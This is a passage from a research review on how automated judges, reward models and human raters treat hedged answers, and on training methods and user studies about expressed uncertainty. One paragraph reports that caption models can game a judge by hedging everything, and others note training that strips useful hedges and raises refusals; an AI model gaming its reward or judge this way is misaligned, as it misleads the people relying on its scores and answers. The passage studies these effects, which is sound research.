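The hedges in EMBER are much stronger. The three most common of its 20 phrases are "I'm not sure", "I cannot say for certain" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". The list also includes "I don't know" and "seems unlikely", but not "I think" or "probably". An answer that opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" comes close to declining the question, and one that opens with "seems unlikely" comes close to denying what follows. Together with "I don't know", these two phrases make up about a fifth of EMBER's hedges, by the published proportions.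 GPT-4o may have marked some of those answers as incorrect because it took them as refusals or denials. Even if it did, it still judged them less accurately than the human graders, who marked a sample of the same answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

Awkward wording may also have contributed. The PolyJudge-Uncertain pilot shows that unnatural sentences can produce what looks like a large penalty for hedging. EMBER checked its items by hand and edited about 2% of the single answers and 4% of the pairs, but one of its published examples still reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

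The tasks differ in difficulty too. PolyJudge-Uncertain has one-sentence answers that either clearly match the key or clearly don't, and GPT-4o-mini marked 99.8% of them correctly. EMBER's answers are harder to compare with the key. For example, one says that jelly beans became associated with Easter "in the early 20th century", the key says "1930s", and the human label is "correct". A hedge can more easily affect the verdict when the match is doubtful.

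The two audits also used different judges. Among EMBER's five judges, the penalty for hedging on GPT-4's correct answers ranged from 3 to 47 points, so a result from GPT-4o-mini alone is weak evidence about other models. Neither audit varied the strength of the hedge while keeping the judge and questions the same, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes to the disagreement. The two results are compatible if mild hedges lower scores only slightly when the judge has a clear answer key, strong hedges lower them a lot with some judges, and any hedge can decide a comparison between equally good answers.

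### Single and pairwise grading

Other experiments support the idea that style has more influence when judges compare answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four open models as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive tone, and asked again. The new tone reversed 35.5% of preferences when judges compared the two answers directly, but only 9.0% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

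In another test, both answers followed a set of formatting instructions perfectly, and the prompt told the judges to assess only that. The judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of pairs when comparing the answers directly, but gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can miss small but real differences. The rewriting also changed more than adding a phrase such as "I am certain" would, because the instructions asked for an authoritative and persuasive tone throughout.

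Judges also choose winners when they score two answers almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. In the comparisons, about one verdict in seven went against the judge's own majority for that pair. GPT-4o-mini was far more consistent in PolyJudge-Uncertain, where it never chose the hedged answer when both answers were right, so random choices between equal answers can't explain its preference there.

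Hedges sometimes do more damage in single grading than in pairwise grading. In EMBER, with GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4's right answers lost 19 points when hedged in single grading, while a hedged right reply in a pair lost only 5. Each of those pairs also contained a wrong reply, so the judge could choose by correctness rather than style. Pairwise grading is most vulnerable when the answers are about equally good, which is common when developers compare two strong models.

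### Judges without a key and more recent judges

All of EMBER's judges are 2024 models. PolyJudge-Uncertain appeared in July 2026 but used GPT-4o-mini, which also dates from 2024. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and neither audit shows how these would treat hedged answers.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer judges on 351 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A language model rewrote the better answer to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more assertive. The judges had no answer key. After the rewriting, GPT-3.5-turbo changed 35.3% of its originally correct verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 11.6%, o4-mini 10.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5.9%. Four small models trained specifically for grading changed between 26.3% and 68.4%, higher rates than those of two general-purpose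 models of similar size.

The stronger judges in this test were less easily swayed, but the figures don't isolate the effect of hedging because both answers changed. Some of the changed verdicts were also probably noise. Across all 12 kinds of alteration that Zhou and colleagues tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of bias. The researchers had also removed pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer preferred the better answer after the rewriting, which were probably among those most likely to mislead other judges.

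Hedges can also lower marks when a judge grades one answer at a time without an answer key. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven fairly small models grade answers from mock job interviews, in a confident version and a hedged one. On a five-point scale, the confident answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. Some of the hedges were words such as "sort of" and "relatively", which can make the content vaguer. An interviewer may also legitimately care about how candidates present themselves, so a lower mark is less clearly wrong here than when a judge is checking a fact such as a date.

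A judge without an answer key has a better reason to count a hedge against an answer, because hedges in ordinary answers are evidence of error. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, only one is hedged, and the judge can't otherwise tell which is right. In the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, the odds of hedging were 2.45 times as high on wrong answers as on right ones. If the two answers come from models like these, the judge will be right about 71% of the time by choosing the unhedged answer (2.45 divided by 3.45). An audit attaches hedges to right and wrong answers alike, which makes this strategy useless, so a judge that relies on a fair clue in ordinary grading will look biased in the audit.

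A judge doesn't need to treat hedging as a sign of error if it has an answer key or can work out the answer itself. Hedging also loses its value as a sign once developers notice that judges prefer plain answers and train their models to stop hedging.

### Telling a judge to ignore the hedge

Lee and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt with Llama-3-70B. One added the warning "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving", and the other asked the judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage-point drop from hedging the right answer in each case.

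| Prompt | Single grading with a key (GPT-4's answers) | Pairs without a key |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With the warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| With written reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |

The warning made little difference. Writing out its reasoning helped the judge with pairs, perhaps because it could work out the right answer. Its accuracy on plain pairs also rose, from 88.5% to 94.8%. In single grading, the answer key already supplied the right answer, and the reasoning may have let the judge focus more on the expressed doubt.

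This did not fully test whether instructions can remove the bias, because "may be deceiving" encourages a judge to distrust hedges rather than ignore them and mark only the content. Datta and Baitalik did not test an instruction to ignore hedges either. In the formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues, the judges were given a narrow instruction about what to assess, but tone still affected their choices. Kharchenko and colleagues tried three methods of reducing the penalty. Some models improved a good deal, while others kept their bias or became worse.

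Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, offer a possible reason why instructions are unreliable. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 qualities such as clarity and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 86% of the time, on average, about which answer had more of a given quality. The judges differed in how much weight they gave each quality in the overall choice. A judge might therefore recognise that a hedge leaves the content unchanged and still give the hedge more weight than the person running the test wants.

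It may be easier to change these weights outside the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons on the separate qualities but recalculated the weights from a set of reference verdicts. Average agreement with other reference verdicts rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. They did not test hedging on its own, but a tester could use the same method to give expressed confidence no weight. Another option is to retrain the judge. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples in which style and quality conflicted, and report that this reduced bias while mostly preserving the judges' general ability.

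### Whether favouring the plain answer is a mistake

In PolyJudge-Uncertain, the judge had to decide which answer was more correct and could declare a tie. Both answers were correct, so a tie was the right verdict. The instructions covered only correctness, which is different from how fully an answer commits the speaker to the truth. "It is the Moon" arguably does that more fully than "I think it is the Moon" and is in that sense a better answer, but it is not more correct.

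An automated judge can reasonably prefer the more direct answer if its prompt asks which answer is more useful or forces a choice between two correct answers. The tester would be mistaken to treat a forced choice as evidence that one model knows more than the other.

The judge's preference for plain right answers is partly justified, because a reader may spend time checking a hedged right answer or discard it. The Brier score also favours plain right answers, but it penalises confident errors more heavily than hedged ones. GPT-4o-mini did not penalise confident errors. It rated most pairs of wrong answers as ties, and when it did choose, it favoured the plain answer by 116 to 30. Confident wording therefore helped when the answer was right and was not penalised when it was wrong, which gives a model no incentive to hedge.

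A preference for assertive answers can change a ranking of models even if it only breaks ties. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked models in a comparison of six and rewrote their answers to sound more assertive, intending to leave the facts unchanged. Models near the bottom rose sharply under pairwise grading. Rankings changed less when each answer was scored separately. Developers who train a reward model on these pairwise verdicts would build the same preference into it.

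An invented example shows how much accuracy a judge's preference for plain answers can hide. Two models answer the same 100 questions. The first gets 80 right and never hedges. The second gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and it hedges on 20 answers: its 10 wrong ones, and 10 that both models got right. Suppose the judge always picks a right answer over a wrong one, picks the plain answer when both are right but only one is hedged, and otherwise declares a tie. The second model wins the 10 questions that only it got right and loses the 10 on which it hedged a right answer. The two models draw, even though the second got more answers right and hedged all of its errors. If the judge had ignored hedging, the second model would have won 10 to 0.

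## Human raters and the models trained on their preferences

The human graders in EMBER had an answer key, and they graded hedged answers about as accurately as plain ones. People who rate chatbot answers for developers usually don't have a key. They read one or two replies, perhaps look something up, and record which reply is better or how good each one is. If they rate hedged answers lower, models trained on their ratings can learn to stop hedging.

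### Errors that raters missed

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how an answer's tone affects raters who have no answer key. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions had the models sound cautious and uncertain in some runs, as if they didn't know the topic, and authoritative and persuasive in others, as if they knew it very well. Crowdworkers marked the answers for seven kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a sample more carefully themselves.

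| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the ordinary answers and nearly all of those in the assertive ones. They also got the order backwards, finding the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The researchers' percentages imply samples of about 50 to 60 answers per row, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% on the assertive answers is much too large to be due to chance.

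The cautious answers are harder to interpret because the instruction changed their content as well as their tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the figures above and report similar conclusions with them included, but the remaining cautious answers were still shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Some also changed the subject, as when a model asked how to make sloe gin replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin. The study therefore can't show how raters would treat the same answer with only "I think" added. Its result for assertive answers is firmer, since refusals don't explain why raters overlooked so many errors in them.

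Checking facts also takes time that raters may not have. The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker would spend less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Refusals, which are easy to spot, lowered overall quality scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because better answers sound more assertive.

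### Hedges in early preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against hedges in the later stages of training. They first tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using questions about capital cities and replies in 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86.

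They then examined four sets of preference data used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and strengtheners appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text. They chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text. Like EMBER's automated judges, the raters penalised doubt without rewarding displays of certainty.

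The preference data alone can't prove that raters disliked the hedges themselves. The texts in each pair differed in content as well as wording, and hedged answers tend to be wrong more often, so raters may have rejected some of them for their errors. The reward model's scores are better evidence of a bias against the wording, because the questions were the same and the replies differed mainly in how they expressed confidence.

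Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. They prompted three versions of GPT-3 (the base model, one fine-tuned on examples of good answers, and one trained further on preferences) and the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the preference-trained ones used more strengtheners. Raters did not favour strengtheners, but many of the prompts asked the models to express how certain they were. This discouraged plain answers and left a choice between hedges and strengtheners, and strengtheners had the higher reward.

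These models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may have changed more than the preference training between versions. The comparison also covers only English.

### Newer reward models

A later study found the same bias towards high certainty in both a reward model and a chat model trained directly on preferences, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 survey of how models express doubt in words. The survey also found that the frequency of hedges in training text varies by subject, so preference training is probably not the only influence on how often models hedge.

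Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Four were near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study. They compared plain answers such as "The answer is 1756" with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The table gives the average share of cases in which each model scored the right answer above a plain wrong one. The first results column is calculated by adding the published hedging penalty to the second.

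| Reward model | Right answer plain | Right answer hedged | Right answer hedged, after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 72% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 60% |
| OpenAssistant (older) | 50% | 40% | 49% |

The average penalty was 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the ranking at the time, scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one less than half the time. When the hedged and plain answers were both wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in only about 5% of cases.

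Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer last. The Brier score gives the same order if readers take a hedge as moderate confidence. The newer reward models followed the first part of this order but not the rest.

The older model had the smallest penalty, but it did no better than chance on plain answers, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its small penalty is therefore not evidence that the bias has grown. The results do show that better reward models still have the bias, at least for short factual answers and a fairly strong hedge.

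The last column shows the effect of a simple repair. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity separately for hedged and plain answers, took the difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This eliminated nearly all of the penalty, and average accuracy on a broader test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They did not use the repaired models to train a chat model, so it is unknown how much the repair would change the hedging users see.

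Preference data can also push a reward model toward favoring hedged answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a 2026 study of reward models trained on harmful data, included a comparison model whose training pairs had more hedges in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. On separate test pairs, the correlation between the difference in reward and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 after it. The chosen answers were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so hedging may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result suggests that developers could reduce a bias against hedging by changing the preference data.

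### How a small penalty becomes a habit

A slight preference among raters can nearly eliminate hedging in a trained model. Suppose raters who see two equally good answers choose the plain one 55% of the time and the hedged one 45%. Reward models usually learn to predict such choices with the formula

chance of choosing the plain answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the plain answer's reward minus the hedged answer's. To predict 55%, the reward model needs a difference of about 0.2. By the same formula, the 5.9-point difference in the OpenAssistant model's scores would predict that raters choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time. The preference data showed a much weaker tendency, so the reward model may have greatly exaggerated it, although the short replies about capitals could also have been unlike its training data.

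The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers with higher rewards. A common method subtracts a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of a hedged answer by e^(−d/β), where d is how much lower the hedged answer's reward is. If the starting model hedges 20% of its answers and d is 0.2, the trained model would hedge about 3% of them with β at 0.1, and about 0.5% with β at 0.05. Real training usually stops before this point, but it still reduces hedging.

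Some training methods can amplify a small difference in reward even further. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula for one of them, GRPO. The method generates several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose eight answers are all right, but the four plain ones earn 1.00 and the four hedged ones earn 0.98. The plain answers get +1 and the hedged ones −1, the same values that four right answers at 1.00 and four wrong ones at 0 would get. So when a model already answers a question correctly every time, a tiny difference in reward for style can affect training as much as the difference between right and wrong.

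The model can also change its wording more easily than its knowledge. It may be unable to give the right date for an obscure battle, but it can drop "I think" from any answer. If the penalty for hedging doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, training removes useful hedges along with needless ones. And if raters overlook errors in assertive answers, as the crowdworkers did, a confident wrong answer may score higher than a hedged one.

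The evidence for each step is stronger than the evidence for the whole chain. Researchers have measured raters, reward models and finished chat models separately, but none of these studies traced one set of ratings through to a change in how a chat model hedges.

### Putting a scoring rule in the reward

On questions with known answers, developers can train a model without raters by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the raters' bias, but a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident error costs no more than a doubtful one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to this reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and uses the reward

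R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.84 at 60%. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% and −0.36 at 60%.

One worry is that the model might sacrifice accuracy to look well calibrated. With the Brier score alone, this would pay. An honest answer at 60% confidence has an expected score of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores a perfect 0. The added point for a right answer removes this incentive. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

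p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, reporting q = p is best. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If a model gives 1756 a 60% chance and 1757 a 30% chance, the expected reward is 0.36 for answering 1756, 0.09 for answering 1757, and still 0 for a deliberate error.

Some proper scoring rules can make a deliberate error score better than an honest answer. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer at 60% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberate error would get 0. Damani and colleagues prove that rules that cap the penalty can avoid this problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

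The reward also reflects how well a model's answers serve users with different tolerances for error. Suppose a user relies on an answer only when its confidence reaches some threshold t. The user then scores 1 − t if the answer is right and −t if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, also from 2026, shows that the RLCR reward is exactly twice the user's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

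The proof identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. To test whether it does, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, once on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs (HotpotQA) and once on mathematics. They compared RLCR with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without the squaring in Murphy's version.

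| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Right | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
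| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | Ordinary | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

On HotpotQA, the ordinary model resembles answerer A from the earlier example, who claimed 100% confidence every time. It got 37% of the answers wrong, and its Brier score was 0.37. The RLCR model did much better, with a score of 0.21, but most of the gain came from correcting overconfidence. If it had given 62% confidence for every answer, as answerer B might have, its score would have been about 0.24.

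Accuracy changed little in most cases. The largest loss was in a mathematics variant first trained to imitate written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The researchers suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

The RLCR reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, asking the ordinary model for this analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

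Calibration remained poor on unfamiliar subjects, where a gap of 0.21 or 0.25 could easily mislead a user. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, one obstacle is that this kind of training can reinforce only confidence levels the model already produces. If the model almost never gives 30%, it has few chances to learn when 30% is right. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

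### Matching hedges to measured confidence

RLCR trains models to state their confidence as a percentage, which ordinary chat answers rarely do. Other methods change an answer's wording to reflect a separate measure of confidence.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a pattern in models' internal activity that controls how doubtful their answers sound. Strengthening or weakening it makes a model hedge more or less. They measured a model's uncertainty by how much its answers to the same question differed in meaning. When the model was less certain than its wording suggested, they strengthened the pattern in proportion to the gap.

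These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | close to 0% | 3.4% |
| Refused to answer | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by about 10 percentage points, but only a third of that drop came from the model hedging its wrong answers. Most of the rest came from refusals, and correct answers also fell by about 2 points. Across the four models tested, confident errors fell by about 30% from their original level. The method therefore prevents wrong answers better than it produces useful hedged ones.

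In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead edit the finished answer. They estimate the model's confidence and correct it using questions with known answers. They then look up hedges that convey about the corrected level and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. In tests on five open models, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set, when it measured confidence by how much repeated answers agreed. It also worked better than asking a model to hedge. The error still fell when the researchers fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another. However, three language models, rather than human readers, judged how confident the answers sounded, though the researchers checked these judgments against human ratings from an earlier study.

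*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to give each sentence a confidence score that matches how consistently the model makes the same claim. Among answers with well-matched scores, training gives extra weight to those where the model also predicted how good the match would be, which improved results by up to 63% over standard training. An editor then turns the scores into hedges suited to the audience. Human evaluators preferred these hedges to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. This suggests that people dislike some hedges because they are clumsy or repetitive, though the evaluators did not compare hedged answers with unhedged ones.

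Since a faithful answer can still be wrong, Liu and colleagues also reward correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy. They leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that magnified a small style penalty in the example above.

### Sounding humble without knowing more

None of these methods is designed to teach a model new facts, so a change in how it hedges doesn't mean it knows more. The methods can still make its answers more informative if the model expresses more doubt mainly about the answers it gets wrong. A model that has only learned a humble tone will sound less sure of all its answers, right or wrong.

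By this test, RLCR changed more than the model's tone. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and RLCR's had 0.69. But much of the information was already in the probabilities that the ordinary model assigned to the words of its answers, which had an AUROC of 0.72, although they were far too high overall. On HotpotQA, then, training seems to have helped the model express uncertainty that was already present in its processing. In mathematics, the same probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, so there training seems to have added something that these probabilities didn't capture.

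The wording changes by Ji and colleagues also added doubt mainly to wrong answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average doubt in Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers rose from 0.49 to 0.61, but in right answers only from 0.17 to 0.20. But in a control experiment on one question set, TriviaQA, adding random patterns to the same answers cut confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as much as the method itself, which cut them to 19.0%. Most of the benefit there came from disturbing answers that the system had already flagged as suspect. On the other two sets, the hedging pattern worked much better than random ones.

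Editing finished answers is more likely to add hedges that sound humble but don't indicate which answers are right. Yeh and colleagues' correction normally raises or lowers all confidence levels without changing their order. If the original confidence measure can't separate right answers from wrong ones, the edited hedges can't either, even if they end up as well calibrated as answerer B's constant 70%.

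Models can also learn to hedge because hedging raises their reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares the claims in their captions. To stop a model from gaming the judge by hedging everything, the method allows a few words such as "possibly" and "seems", and more of them in longer captions. Each extra hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by nearly 40%. The penalty depends only on the number of hedges, so a caption that expresses well-founded doubt about five details of a blurry photograph loses as much as one that hedges five obvious details.

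## What users do with hedged answers

Training a model to hedge in the right places achieves little unless it helps users make better decisions. Experiments with users measure how much people like an answer, how much they believe it, and how well they decide with its help. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that researchers who study automation similarly distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice.

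Users' annoyance at a hedged answer, or their belief in it, doesn't always show whether the hedge improved their decisions. One user may find "I'm not sure, but it was 1760" annoying, but look up the date and avoid an error. Another may believe hedged answers less but decide no better, because they now reject right answers along with wrong ones. To show that a hedge helped, a study has to record people's decisions separately for right and wrong answers.

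### Satisfaction with answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 US adults to rate an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written true and false answers to the same questions, and each participant saw one reply per question. In one group, half the replies were true and half were false. In four other groups, the researchers replaced two or four answers with refusals, such as "I am unable to answer that question."

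On a five-point satisfaction scale, participants rated the refusals about 1.9 points below the other replies, and the false answers about 0.75 points below the true ones. They also rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, so they could partly tell the two apart.

These participants did not regard the false answers as plainly false, so the results don't show that people prefer a falsehood to an honest refusal. The average accuracy rating across all answers was 3.5. True and false answers were equally common, so the false ones would have averaged about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. Participants also did not have to act on the answers, so believing a false one had no consequences for them.

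The low scores for refusals are also weak evidence about hedges, because a hedged answer, unlike a refusal, still gives the reader a claim to use or check. The researchers asked how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer", so a reply without an answer was bound to score badly.

When the system refused only twice, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. Although single refusals irritated users, overall ratings of the system did not differ between the groups, except among people who strongly disliked uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others, and they were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

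Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes declined to answer as no more accurate than those of a system that never declined. They were right, because the researchers had spread the refusals evenly over the questions, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. The experiment therefore can't show how people would treat a system that declined mainly when it would have been wrong.

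### How hedges change what people believe

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a reply. The reply explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a simple physics problem or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Some participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which was a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" next to source icons. Others saw only the icons, or nothing extra.

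People rated a reply's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when it came with a sign of high confidence, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. Their ratings of right and wrong replies also differed by only about 0.15 points, so the sign of confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was right. The sign had about the same effect on right and wrong replies, and it could not help people tell them apart because the researchers had attached high and low confidence to both alike.

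The researchers then told participants whether the reply was right. Average trust rose by 0.45 points if it was, and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell more after confident errors than after hedged ones, and suggest that chatbots should lean towards caution. Part of that difference may arise because participants had trusted confident replies more to begin with. Once people knew whether the reply was right, the type of indicator they had seen no longer made a detectable difference to their trust.

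Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest another reason why the indicators had such small effects. Some took a confidence figure to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that a very confident AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A user who reads 85% this way will check less than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

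When an AI's answer is right, hedging it reduces how far users move towards it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of hedging in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI's hedged, plain or strengthened reply, and judge again. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged reply, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after a strengthened one. Wu and colleagues call the plain replies "medium confidence", but those replies contained no hedges, so the result does not support mild hedging. It matches the preference for plain wording among automated judges and human raters.

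On the factual claims, the AI was always right, although participants didn't know it. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 80% after they read its replies. Every hedge on these claims was needless and could only make people less likely to accept a correct answer. Across both tasks, people moved away from the AI's position in about 23% of the hedged trials and 18% of the others. Because the AI made no factual errors, the experiment could measure the harm from hedging but not its benefit as a warning about such errors.

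Hedges that reflect a model's internal confidence can make users' beliefs more accurate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

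The researchers then rewrote the explanations to begin by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the answers' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The test favoured hedging somewhat, because Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. Matched wording would convey less information on a run of easy questions. The measured improvement was also in participants' beliefs, and they might still have acted badly on them.

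### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

The clearest evidence on decisions comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which used recordings of a puzzle game where a person and an AI rebuild a four-piece pattern. Only the person sees the pattern, and only the AI sees the 24 available pieces, many of which look alike. The person describes a piece, and the AI places one and replies. In its reply, the AI often just repeated the person's description. If there were two pink spirals, the person couldn't tell from "I placed the pink spiral" which one the AI had chosen.

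The researchers showed these games to 210 adults in Britain, who took the person's side. For each selected move, participants estimated the chance that the AI had picked the right piece and rated how confident it sounded. They then chose to accept the move, have the AI undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more exact instruction. The AI was right on only about 36% of the moves in the study.

Five groups judged the same moves, each with different information. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates. A decision counts as good if the participant accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one.

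| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42 |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56 |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67 |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68 |

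People accepted right and wrong moves equally often with the original messages. When given a description and well-placed hedges, they accepted fewer than half as many wrong moves but nearly as many right ones, and did about as well as people who could see the board.

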